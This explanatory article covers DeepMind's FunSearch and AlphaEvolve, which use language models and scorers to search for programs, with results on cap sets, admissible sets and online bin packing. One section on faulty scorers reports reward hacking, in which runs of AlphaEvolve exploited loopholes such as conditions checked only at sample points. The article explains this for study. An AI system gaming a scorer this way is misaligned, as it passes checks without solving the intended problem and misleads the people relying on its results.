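# Evaluator-driven program search in mathematics: the FunSearch and AlphaEvolve results

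## How a language model and a scorer search for programs

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are computer systems from Google DeepMind that search for mathematical objects, such as large sets of points, dense packings of spheres, and graphs with many edges. They search indirectly, by generating programs. A large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives) writes a program, and a fixed piece of code runs it and returns a number. Programs with high numbers go back to the language model as material for new ones. FunSearch came first, in 2023. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, reported using it to find a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line, larger than any known before. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented its successor, which runs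 on Google's Gemini models, in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

The scorer, also called an evaluator or a verifier, is the fixed code that runs each program and gives it a score. A program that the language model writes is a candidate program, and the mathematical object that the program outputs is a construction. There can be millions of candidates, and nobody reads them while the search runs. The search keeps or discards them based on their scores, so if the scorer checks the wrong thing, the search will favor programs that score well but don't solve the intended problem.

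### The loop, step by step

The user supplies a scorer and a starting program. The starting program can perform very poorly as long as it runs, so a function that returns zero for every input is enough. In FunSearch, the user also writes a skeleton of fixed code containing one function for the language model to rewrite. In AlphaEvolve, the user marks the parts of a file that may change and describes the problem in ordinary language.

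The system then picks programs to build on. FunSearch groups together programs that got identical scores on every test input, and chooses group i, with score s_i, with probability

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),

where T is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. With T = 1, a group that scores 5 is about 2.7 times as likely to come up as a group that scores 4. With T = 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as likely. Weak programs keep some chance, which matters because a weak program sometimes contains the idea that a strong one lacks. Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

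The language model then writes a new program based on the chosen ones. FunSearch's prompt contains two of the chosen programs, labeled version 0 and version 1 in order of increasing score, and the opening line of a version 2 for the model to complete. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain a parent program, several others for inspiration, their scores, and any equations or papers the user wants to include. Its language models usually output edits, each consisting of the lines to find and the lines to replace them with.

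The system runs the new program, and the scorer grades its output. FunSearch typically does this for several problem sizes and combines the scores, for instance by averaging them. It discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid object. AlphaEvolve can run easy tests before hard ones, so that a broken program uses little computing time.

Surviving programs return to the population, and the loop starts again. To keep the population from settling on one mediocre idea, FunSearch splits it into separate "islands" that evolve independently. Every four hours, it wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. AlphaEvolve's database is partly based on the same scheme.

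Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution improves the search or whether a good language model would do as well through repeated attempts alone. They gave the model the same starting program every time instead of drawing on a population of earlier programs. With the same amount of computation, the search did clearly worse on both problems they tried, fast matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere. They averaged only three runs per setting, but this is still decent evidence that the accumulated programs matter.

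Only fixed code judges the candidates, except that AlphaEvolve can optionally use a language model to grade properties that are hard to write down as code, such as a program's simplicity. Those grades can steer the search or eliminate candidates. For most mathematical problems the scorer is much simpler. Novikov and colleagues give the example of searching for a large graph with some property, where the scorer runs the candidate program, checks that the property holds, and returns the size of the graph.

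### Why search over programs

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of the pairs. Suppose you want a graph on 50 vertices that has as many edges as possible but contains no triangle and no cycle of length four. The usual method is to start with a random graph, add or remove an edge, keep the change if it helps, and repeat until no single change helps. This is fast and takes little computation, but it tends to get stuck at a graph that is far from the best.

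*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to explain why one might evolve code that builds the graph rather than the graph itself. The best graph on 50 vertices, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly symmetric and can be described by a short program. The many messy graphs where ordinary search gets stuck may have no short description, so a search through short programs tends to avoid them. Many different programs can also build the best graph, which gives the search more than one way to find it.

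Romera-Paredes and colleagues make a similar argument. They found a collection of more than 200,000 vectors that a program a few lines long can generate. They suggest that FunSearch looks, loosely, for objects of low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning objects that a short program can produce. This hypothesis is plausibly right for the problems where FunSearch did well, but searching for such objects doesn't help when the best object has no clear pattern.

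The other difficulty is that calling a language model takes far longer than flipping an edge in a graph, so ordinary search can examine millions of objects in the time a language model takes to write a few programs. Georgiev and colleagues address this with what they call search mode, in which the candidate program is itself a search procedure. The program gets a fixed time limit, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best construction it finds in that time. Each call to the language model therefore produces a program that searches millions of constructions.

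A search-mode program receives the best construction found so far and has to improve on it. Early in a run, the most successful programs tend to be crude ones that make large gains from a random start, while later ones refine a construction that is already good. The final construction may come from a chain of these specialized programs. That makes it hard to interpret how the search reached it, but anyone can check the construction itself.

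In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve evolves one program that must produce a good construction for every problem size n, and the scorer runs it on a range of sizes. The aim is for the language model to spot a pattern in the best small cases and turn it into a general rule. Georgiev and colleagues found this harder than search mode, though it produced some of the results that excited them most. Oddly, the system was more likely to find a rule that worked for other sizes when they showed it less, limiting it to the best solutions for small n.

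Novikov and colleagues guess that direct construction works better for very symmetric objects and search programs work better for irregular ones.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve compared

The white paper on AlphaEvolve contains a comparison of the two systems, which comes to this:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
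| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to score a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Choice of language model | small models; larger ones bring no benefit | stronger models help |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier programs only | earlier programs, background and feedback |
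| Scores to maximise | one | several at once |

This is the developers' own list of capabilities and typical behaviour, not a direct test of both systems on the same problem. Still, the differences are related. FunSearch used a small, fast language model and about a million samples, with most of the structure already in the skeleton. Romera-Paredes and colleagues saw the model as a source of varied, grammatical code with an occasional good idea. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples because its stronger model is given more information and can write a substantial piece of software each time. With fewer samples to score, it can spend much longer on each one.

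Scoring programs on several measures can help even when the user cares about only one. Programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, and Novikov and colleagues suspect that showing the language model a more varied set of programs in its prompt leads it to write more varied new ones.

On one fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included a few cheap ones, possibly because the cheap models added variety.

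Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in all. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of them, matched it in 36, and fell short in the remaining eight. (An older tally, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), covers a list of just over 50 problems, with about 75% matched and 20% improved. The two are easy to mix up.)

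Some of the 67 problems had already been completely solved, so no system could do more than match the known solution. The improvements were mostly small, and Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that a specialist could probably have found any one of them in a few months. He was impressed that the team got comparable results in a day or two each, often in fields where none of them was an expert. But the team reports that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the particular problem wrote the prompt. The team also set out to publish every problem they attempted, including the failures, which makes their tally more informative than a list of successes would be.

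### A pentagon and a faulty scorer

With five vertices, the graph problem is small enough to solve on paper. The task is to find the largest number of edges the graph can have without containing a triangle or a 4-cycle.

The answer is 5, which the pentagon achieves. Suppose the starting program draws the five vertices in a row and joins each to the next. That graph is legal and scores 4. The language model changes the program so that it also joins the last vertex to the first, and the score rises to 5. If another rewrite joins every pair of vertices, the graph has ten edges but contains many triangles, so a correct scorer rejects it.

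If the scorer lacks the line that checks for 4-cycles, the search can reach a higher score. The complete bipartite graph K(2,3) has two vertices on the left and three on the right, with each vertex on the left joined to each one on the right. It has 6 edges and no triangle, so the faulty scorer gives it 6 and ranks it above the pentagon, even though it contains three 4-cycles.

A scorer like this one is loose, meaning that it gives high scores to some objects that fail the mathematical conditions. K(2,3) is a spurious solution because it scores high but fails those conditions. It has the most edges possible in a triangle-free graph on five vertices, so it does solve a different problem.

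A scorer that tests for every violation can still be loose if its penalties are too small. Many scorers subtract a penalty for each violation instead of rejecting an illegal object outright, because a graded score shows whether the search is making progress and a flat rejection doesn't. For example, adding one chord to the pentagon gains an edge but creates one triangle and one 4-cycle. If the penalty for each violation is less than half the value of an edge, the illegal graph scores higher than the pentagon.

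With five vertices, a score of 6 would look suspicious because the true maximum is easy to work out. In an open problem, nobody knows the true maximum, so a score above the record could come from a discovery or from a missing line of code in the scorer, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

### What one construction can prove

A bound is a proven limit on an unknown quantity. The pentagon has five edges and contains nothing forbidden, so the maximum for five vertices is at least 5, which is a lower bound. Another allowed graph might still have 6 edges. Ruling that out requires an upper bound, which is a claim about every graph on five vertices.

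A graph on five vertices with no cycles of length three or four has a maximum of 5 edges. With five or more edges, it must contain a cycle, and that cycle must have length five and pass through every vertex. Any further edge would be a chord of this pentagon and create a triangle.

A computer can also check every graph quickly when there are few vertices. Five vertices have ten possible edges, which makes 1,024 graphs. Fifty vertices have 1,225 possible edges, which makes 2^1,225 graphs, far too many for any computer to check.

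When the problem is to make something as small as possible, a valid construction proves an upper bound, and the hard part is to show that nothing smaller exists. Whether the goal is to minimize or maximize, a construction proves only one of the two bounds, and Georgiev and colleagues say that in many of their problems AlphaEvolve could address only one. A single example can settle a question if the conjecture is that no such example exists. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on that project, says in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that such tools let him quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples. Finding none is some encouragement to look for a proof, but it doesn't prove the inequality.

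### Three questions to ask of a score

Even on the side that a construction can settle, a high score may mislead. There are three separate things to ask.

1. Does the code test the conditions stated in the problem?
2. Do the tested cases cover the whole claim?
3. Is the stated quantity the one that the mathematicians wanted?

K(2,3) is a failure on the first count, because the problem forbids 4-cycles and the code doesn't check for them. The fix is to add that check and run the search again.

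A scorer can fail in coverage even with both tests in place. Suppose it is used in generalizer mode on a program that joins n vertices in a ring. The scorer runs the program at n = 5 and n = 6, where the ring is the best possible graph, and gives it full marks. Someone then claims that the ring is best for every n from 5 upward. This is false at n = 7, where joining the seventh vertex to two opposite corners of a hexagon gives 8 edges with no triangle or 4-cycle, while the ring has only 7. The scorer's marks were all correct, but they covered only n = 5 and n = 6. Even with more tests, a claim about every n would need a proof, because no finite list of sizes covers them all.

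The quantity being maximised may also not be what people wanted to know. For example, a mathematician who asks for the most edges a graph can have without triangles or 4-cycles may really care about how fast that maximum grows with the number of vertices. The value for five vertices is then nearly useless to her, even if it is correct and fully checked. Better code won't fix this, so somebody who knows the subject has to decide whether the quantity was worth maximising.

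AI researchers have two terms for this kind of problem. Specification gaming means satisfying an objective as written while missing what its designer intended. Reward hacking means getting a high reward or score by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is defined or computed, without doing the intended task. Georgiev and colleagues use the term "cheating phenomenon" for runs in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up. Loopholes arose, for example, when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function never going below zero, but the scorer checked it only at separate points.

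The pentagon example requires no motive, though the word "cheating" suggests one. The language model can propose K(2,3) without any intent to exploit the scorer, and the loop will keep it because 6 is more than 5. Selection over thousands of candidates will tend to find whatever gaps the scorer has, whether or not anything in the system represents them as gaps.

It therefore matters who writes the scorer, and it is nearly always the user. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months uncovering the unstated constraints that steered AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. This work is now spreading beyond a few research groups. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced the general release in July 2026 in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The service includes the language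 models, the program database and the code that builds the prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer is responsible for the scorer.

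## Cap sets: 512 points in eight dimensions

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are made of vectors whose entries are all 0, 1 or 2. A vector in dimension n is a list of n such entries. Arithmetic wraps around at 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. A cap set is a collection of these vectors in which no three different ones add up to the all-zero vector, and the problem is to find the largest cap set in a given dimension.

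Three entries add up to 0 modulo 3 exactly when they are all equal or all different. So three vectors break the rule if every coordinate is either the same in all three or takes each value once. Three such points lie on a line, which may wrap around the edges of the grid. The card game Set is the four-dimensional version, in which each of the 81 cards is a vector and players look for the triples that a cap set must avoid.

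In dimension 2 there are nine points and twelve lines. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. They use only two values, so three of them could form a line only if they agreed in both coordinates, which would make them the same point. No cap set has five points. Each row of the grid can hold at most two, so five points would have to split 2, 2, 1 between the rows. The point alone in its row lies on three other lines, which together contain the remaining four points, so one of those lines must contain two of the four as well as the lone point.

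For the same reason, the 2^n vectors without a 2 form a cap set in every dimension n. Larger cap sets exist from dimension 3 onward. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only for dimensions 1 to 6, where it is 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112. Dimension 8 has 6,561 vectors, and *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of combinations to consider at roughly 10^760, which is too many to check one by one.

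Terence Tao once called the cap set problem perhaps his favourite open question. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, it is unusual because mathematicians have no consensus about what the answer should be. It is also a test case for other problems about three-way interactions, and a better upper bound for cap sets led directly to results on several of them.

### An evolved ordering inside a fixed procedure

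In the skeleton for cap sets, the language model writes a function called priority, which takes a vector and returns a number. The fixed code computes this number for all 6,561 vectors. It then adds the highest-ranked vector to the set, crosses out every vector that would now complete a line, and repeats these two steps until no vectors are left. This is a greedy algorithm, meaning it takes the best-looking option at each step and never undoes a choice.

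The starting function gives every vector priority 0, and the code breaks ties in dictionary order. In dimension 2, the code takes (0,0) and (0,1), which rule out (0,2). Then it takes (1,0) and (1,1), which rule out everything else, and it stops with the four-point set above. In dimension 8, the same function yields the 256 vectors without a 2, so finding a larger set requires a better ordering.

This design closes the kind of loophole that let K(2,3) through in the pentagon example. The language model controls only the order in which vectors are considered, so a bad priority function can produce a small cap set but never an invalid one. In *FunSearch*, Omar Fawzi (2026), a co-author of the work, gives this guarantee as one reason for the design. The score is the number of vectors in the finished set. Correctness now depends on the few human-written lines that cross vectors out, which a person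 can read.

Oddly, the function ranks every vector before the building starts, without taking into account which vectors are already in the set. Ellenberg and colleagues compare this to a chess engine that ranks all possible moves in advance and always plays the highest-ranked legal one, which would be terrible at chess, but the approach works here. In the supplement to the original paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that they also tried functions that take the current state into account in a more sophisticated way, but got no better results.

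### From 496 to 512

In dimensions 3 to 7, FunSearch matched the largest known cap sets. In dimension 8, the previous record was a set of 496 points, which mathematicians had built by combining lower-dimensional sets in a complicated way. FunSearch found a set of 512 points without being given a method for combining sets.

Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found a 512-point cap set. The search is random, so a single failed run is weak evidence that the method can't find one. The language model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code, and the team did no additional training on the problem.

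Checking the result is much easier than finding it. Given two different vectors x and y, exactly one vector z makes the three add up to zero. Where x and y agree, z has the same entry, and where they differ, z has the remaining value. For example, (0,1,2,0,1,2,0,1) and (0,2,2,1,1,0,0,0) give (0,0,2,2,1,1,0,2). The 512 points form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. For each pair, a program computes the third vector and checks whether it is in the set. If none of these vectors is in the set, the set is a cap set.

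Checking every pair takes about a million simple operations, or about a second on an ordinary laptop. The entries are whole numbers from 0 to 2, so there is no rounding. The pairs cover every way of breaking the rule, so the check leaves no case untested, unlike a check of a few sample sizes. Readers can therefore confirm that a cap set of 512 points exists without trusting Google DeepMind, the language model or the search. The check doesn't show that 513 points are impossible.

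### What the program gave away

The winning priority function is a complicated mix of multipliers such as 1.5 and 0.5, and it's not obvious from the code why it works well. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues looked at the 512 vectors in the order the greedy procedure picked them and noticed that the first 128 contained no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five. A cap set has no inherent order, so a search that returned only the set of points would have left these groups mixed together.

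There are 256 vectors without zeros, and the set contains half of them. To find out which half, the team returned to the code, which repeatedly tests whether entry 1 equals entry 7, entry 2 equals entry 6, and entry 3 equals entry 5 (counting from 0). The team called each such match a reflection and found that the set contains exactly the zero-free vectors with at least two reflections. Reflections also describe the rest of the set, together with some extra conditions that the team worked out from the vectors. The result is a construction that a person can write down, with four families of 128 vectors each.

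The 512-point cap set closely resembles the Hill cap, the 112-point set that is the largest possible in dimension 6. The Hill cap consists of half the zero-free vectors, again selected by counting reflections, plus 80 vectors with three nonzero entries in permitted positions. The resemblance suggests that some pattern might continue into higher dimensions, though two examples are not enough to establish this.

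### Why 512 points say little about growth

Most mathematicians who study cap sets care more about how fast the maximum size grows with the dimension than about dimension 8 itself. If r(n) is the size of the largest cap set in dimension n, then r(n)^(1/n) approaches a constant, C, as n grows. The vectors without a 2 form a cap set of size 2^n, so C is at least 2. Jordan Ellenberg, who later joined the FunSearch work, and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that C is at most about 2.755.

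Any single cap set gives a lower bound on C. For example, joining every ordered pair of vectors from a 512-point cap set in dimension 8, including each vector with itself, gives a cap set of 512² points in dimension 16. Joining k vectors at a time gives 512^k points in dimension 8k, so C is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.181.

This lower bound is weaker than those already known. The Hill cap gives 112^(1/6), or about 2.196, and the record before FunSearch was 2.2180. A cap set in dimension 8 would need at least 586 points to beat that record this way. The 512-point set therefore improved the record for dimension 8 but not the lower bound on C.

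No finite cap set can give the exact value of C this way. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) proved in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* that for every cap set there is another one, in a higher dimension, with a strictly better growth rate. The gain can be tiny. Applied to the record at the time, their construction changes the growth rate only at the 452nd decimal place.

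### Admissible sets

FunSearch improved the bound on C with a different search, for objects called admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets more effectively than by plain repetition. The method dates to work by Robert Calderbank and Peter Fishburn in 1994, which Yves Edel extended in 2004.

The construction starts with three small cap sets A0, A1 and A2 in the same dimension, chosen so that three points never add up to zero if one comes from each set, or if two come from A0 and one from A1 or A2. The vector (1,0,2) represents all the points formed by joining the coordinates of a point of A1, a point of A0 and a point of A2, in that order. Every such vector yields a cap set in three times the dimension. The aim is to combine the cap sets from many vectors without creating a line that contains points from different cap sets.

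An admissible set is a collection of recipes for which this works. Its recipes are vectors with the same length n and the same number w of nonzero entries, and no two have their nonzero entries in the same positions. Any three of them must have a coordinate where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order. Three points built from these recipes, one from each, cannot sum to zero in that coordinate because of how A0, A1 and A2 were chosen, so they cannot form a line. If two of the points come from one recipe and the third from another, the first recipe has a 0 in some position where the other doesn't, and the same argument applies.

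The recipes (0,2,2), (1,0,2) and (1,1,0) are a small example, with middle entries 2, 0 and 1, as required. Two nonzero entries can be placed in a recipe of length 3 in only three ways, so this set is as large as it can be. Mathematicians write I(n,w) for an admissible set that uses every possible choice of positions for the nonzero entries, and A(n,w) for one that may leave some out.

The team again let FunSearch evolve a priority function inside a greedy procedure. This is what came out, next to the previous record by Fred Tyrrell:

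| Admissible set | Vectors | Most possible | Lower bound on C | How it was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(11,7) | 330 | 330 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell, 2022 |
| I(12,7) | 792 | 792 | 2.2184 | FunSearch, no restriction |
| I(15,10) | 3,003 | 3,003 | 2.2194 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
| A(21,15) | 43,596 | 54,264 | 2.2200 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
| A(24,17) | 237,984 | 346,104 | 2.2202 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |

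Most of the gain came after the team read a program and changed the search. The function behind I(12,7) loops over twelve positions, but it uses the position number only through its remainder after division by 4. Each test involves only one of four groups of three positions, such as positions 0, 4 and 8, so rotating the three entries within a group leaves a vector's priority unchanged.

To see the grouping more clearly, Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved the program further under a modified score. They subtracted a tiny penalty for every vector left out of the final set even though the function ranked it above some member. They expected a function that described the set more tightly to be easier to understand, and the resulting program did show the grouping more plainly.

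A symmetric priority function doesn't guarantee a symmetric set, because the greedy procedure might skip one rotated copy of a vector and keep another. The team checked, and the set was symmetric. They then guessed that large symmetric sets exist for other lengths too, and rewrote the fixed code to build only these. The new code represents each group of three entries as one of seven symbols and fills in the rotations afterwards. This shrinks the search enough to handle lengths that were previously infeasible. For length 24, it cuts the number of possible vectors from about 282 billion to about 5.8 million, before the condition on nonzero entries reduces either number.

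Three of five runs found a full I(12,7), and all three sets were symmetric, though fewer than 1% of such sets are. This is good evidence that the symmetry wasn't luck and that searching through short programs favours objects with a pattern. The figure of 2.2202 is partly a human result, because FunSearch produced the first example, and people then noticed the symmetry, guessed that it would generalize and built it into the next search.

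### Which parts of the system mattered

The team tested the components of FunSearch on the symmetric I(15,10) problem, removing one at a time and running each version five times. The full system found the complete set in two of its five runs. With one earlier program in the prompt instead of two, it succeeded once. It never succeeded without the evolution, the separate islands, or the skeleton (so that the model had to write code that outputs the whole ordered list of vectors). The difference between two successes and one in five runs is too small to mean much. The average scores are more informative, and removing the skeleton or the evolution lowered them clearly more than the other changes did.

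Results were slightly worse when the team replaced the language model with StarCoder, a free model with 15 billion parameters. None of its five runs found the full set of 3,003 vectors, though it still found sets large enough to beat Tyrrell's bound. Removing the language model altogether made the results much worse. For this test, the team wrote a program that changes code at random by inserting, deleting and replacing operations, and tuned it with knowledge of FunSearch's best programs. After more than 50 million programs, it had never come within 240 vectors of the full set, while FunSearch found the full set with about two million. The random version still did better than the team expected, which they attributed to the skeleton and the evolutionary algorithm.

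They estimate that a run of two million programs with StarCoder would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented hardware. If a run on the eight-dimensional problem costs about the same, then at 4 successes in 140 attempts, a 512-point set would cost roughly $28,000 to $49,000. That is a lot for an individual but not much for a research group.

The supplement also compares FunSearch with a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy many yes-or-no conditions at once. The team split each problem into 1,024 pieces and ran the solver on every piece for at least 50 hours. Without extra help, the solver found I(9,5) but failed on I(10,6), while FunSearch reached I(12,7). The solver reached I(11,7) with Tyrrell's hand-made restrictions, and FunSearch reached I(15,10) with the symmetry.

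The comparison without extra help is the fairer of the two. In the other, the solver had Tyrrell's restrictions and FunSearch had the symmetry, so the result doesn't show whether a solver that also had the symmetry could have found I(15,10). Both comparisons concern admissible sets, so neither shows how a solver would do on the 512-point problem.

### A version that anyone can run

Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, co-authored the original paper. In *FunSearch*, Google DeepMind's announcement (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), he says of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something." In 2025 he and four colleagues published their own open implementation, which lets a mathematician change a short piece of Python and pick a language model from a commercial provider.

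They tried seven models on cap sets in dimension 8, with eight runs each. The average best score ranged from 348 to 390 depending on the model, and the best of all 56 runs reached 448, well short of 512. (Combining the 112-point Hill cap with the four-point set in dimension 2 also gives 448, so these runs may have found a product of known sets.) The runs were far smaller than the original ones. Even at the original success rate, 56 attempts would miss 512 about one time in five, so this is no evidence against the earlier result. Ellenberg and colleagues worried that newer models might have seen the record-breaking program in their training data, but if these models had, it didn't help them much.

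Price was a poor guide to quality. GPT-4o cost $20 per run and never got past 397, while a small model at 50 cents per run reached 448 twice. Longer runs didn't help either. With one model, a single run on fifty times the budget reached 370, while the best of eight short runs reached 379. The difference is small and comes from very few runs, but the authors also saw little benefit from long runs on their other problems. They recommend many short searches over one long one. They suspect that the model relies too heavily on its own earlier programs, which are included in later prompts.

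One of those other problems asks for as many points as possible on a square grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. The evolved functions almost always favored points near the edge. This makes sense because points that are far apart are less likely to be at exactly equal distances. The authors call this obvious in hindsight, but admit that it hadn't occurred to them until they saw the results of machine searches. The insight is modest, but something similar happened with the symmetric admissible sets.

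They also found that the human-written part matters more than one would expect. When the fixed code removed points from a full grid instead of adding them to an empty one, the evolved functions did worse on average than random choices. Forcing the set to be symmetric raised the best result on a 32 × 32 grid from 46 points to 52, where the true maximum is 56. Results got worse when the function received the points already chosen as input, even though the chess comparison seems to suggest that this would help.

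### How much the result matters

Fawzi and Romera-Paredes called FunSearch's work the first discovery on a challenging open problem made with a language model, and the largest increase in the size of cap sets in 20 years. In the paper, the 20-year claim is about the lower bound on C. The claim is true, but it makes the improvement sound larger than it was. FunSearch raised the bound by 0.0022. The only other improvement the paper lists for that period is Tyrrell's, which raised it by 0.0007, while Edel's in 2004 had raised it by 0.0072. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the new lower bound is still far from the upper bound of 2.755, and the gap is more than 0.5.

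In *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), Tyrrell expected computer searches to produce small improvements with this approach, but no significant ones. He calculated that the six-dimensional cap sets he was combining could never give a lower bound above about 2.233, even if every admissible set he might want existed. FunSearch closed about a seventh of the gap between his bound and that limit, which fits his forecast reasonably well.

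Another criticism concerns how much credit the language model deserves. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that the loop had to run millions of times, and that the model never produced a winning function straight away. A long series of guesses filtered by a scorer can succeed without the model understanding anything about cap sets. The paper also notes that nobody has shown that FunSearch can reach every possible priority function.

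The FunSearch team mostly agrees with the first point, since they believe the model makes little use of the problem's context. But they can reply that random changes to the code, filtered by the same scorer, did much worse. So the model contributes something, even if it's closer to a tendency to propose good programs than to knowledge of cap sets. The second point would matter if anyone claimed that 512 was the maximum, but it doesn't affect whether the 512 points form a cap set.

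In 2025, X-evolve, another search with a language model, found a slightly better admissible set and raised the lower bound on C to 2.2203. Eric Naslund then announced a bound of 2.22175. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, claims a much larger improvement, to just above 2.2292. The proof combines building blocks that may contain lines, and uses a system of markings to ensure that the finished set contains none.

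Lu's construction relies partly on FunSearch's 512-point set. Lu deletes a coordinate from every vector, which makes 160 pairs of points coincide, and builds the seven-dimensional blocks from those 160 positions. If the proof holds up, the set is useful for the growth rate, even though plain repetition of it gives only 2.181. The proof is in a preprint by an independent researcher and depends on a long computer calculation. The calculation uses exact integers and comes with the code to repeat it, but the bound should be considered provisional until others have checked the argument.

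## Bin packing: rules scored on sample instances

FunSearch's developers also tried it on a practical problem, online bin packing. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one arrives. Items must stay where they are placed, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. The problem comes up when a workshop cuts pieces from standard lengths of material, or when a computer cluster assigns jobs to machines.

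Here the search produces a rule for choosing a bin. An evaluator can check a cap set completely, but it can only score a packing rule on examples, because the rule must also work on sequences of items that nobody has seen yet.

The two standard rules are first fit, which puts each item in the earliest-opened bin that has room for it, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin that has room. Both open a new bin only when no open bin has room.

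Suppose the capacity is 10 and the items are 4, 5, 6 and 5, in that order. Best fit and first fit both put the 4 and the first 5 together, which leaves a gap of 1. The 6 then goes in a second bin, which has only 4 units left, so the last 5 needs a third. A rule that never leaves a gap of 1 would put the first 5 in a new bin instead. The 6 would then fill the first bin exactly, and the last 5 would fill the second. The items have a total size of 20, so no rule could use fewer than two bins.

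This doesn't make the rule better in general. If the sequence had stopped after the 4 and the 5, the rule would have used two bins and best fit only one. Whether a gap of 1 is worth avoiding depends on how common items of size 1 are later in the sequence, because the space is lost if none come to fill it.

### What FunSearch evolved

The language model writes a function that takes the size of the new item and the space left in each bin that can hold it, and returns a number for each of those bins. Fixed code then puts the item in the bin with the highest number. The search starts from best fit, which takes one line of code in this form. The scorer packs a set of training instances, each a sequence of items, and returns the negative of the number of bins used.

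Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the search on two kinds of data. The first imitates the OR-Library, a public collection of test problems, with bins of capacity 150 and item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. They used 20 training instances of 120 items each, and chose the final rule by its results on 20 further instances of 250 items. The second has bins of capacity 100 and item sizes from a Weibull distribution, which here is hump-shaped and centres on about 40. Sizes in many real scheduling problems have a similar distribution. They used five training instances of 5,000 items and another five to choose the rule.

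They then tested the chosen rules on other instances of the same two kinds. The table gives the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a lower bound that holds even when all the items are known in advance.

| Test set | Instances | Items in each | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 20 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 20 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
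| OR3 | 20 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 20 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull 5k | 5 | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull 10k | 5 | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull 100k | 1 | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The gain on OR1 is tiny. Each OR1 instance needs about 50 bins, so the evolved rule saves roughly one bin for every four instances. On OR4 it saves about ten bins per instance. The largest Weibull instance needs about 40,000 bins, and the evolved rule wastes about 12 bins, compared with about 1,500 for best fit.

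Good packing rules are also much easier to find than a 512-point cap set. All ten repeat runs on the Weibull data produced rules that beat both classical ones, with an average excess of 0.44% on the 10,000-item instances. Other groups have had similar results on the OR sets. *X-evolve* (2025) reports scores comparable to FunSearch's after about 100 calls to a language model. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) used bin packing to test a separate implementation and got the same 5.30% on OR1.

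In the repeat runs, the team excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins. They trained on 5,000 items and tested on 10,000, so a rule that depended on the number of bins might not carry over. That would be a small example of overfitting, or fitting the scored examples so closely that performance suffers elsewhere.

### How the best OR rule works

The best rule for the OR data is a list of if-statements with ten thresholds, some of which make no difference. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what the rule does. If the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, the rule picks roughly the tightest fit. Otherwise it picks the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. A new bin always meets this condition, so the rule never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units.

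This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 19 stays empty and a gap of 21 fits only an item of size 20 or 21. Best fit often creates such gaps. The evolved rule leaves either a tiny gap or enough room for another item, much like the rule in the example with capacity 10.

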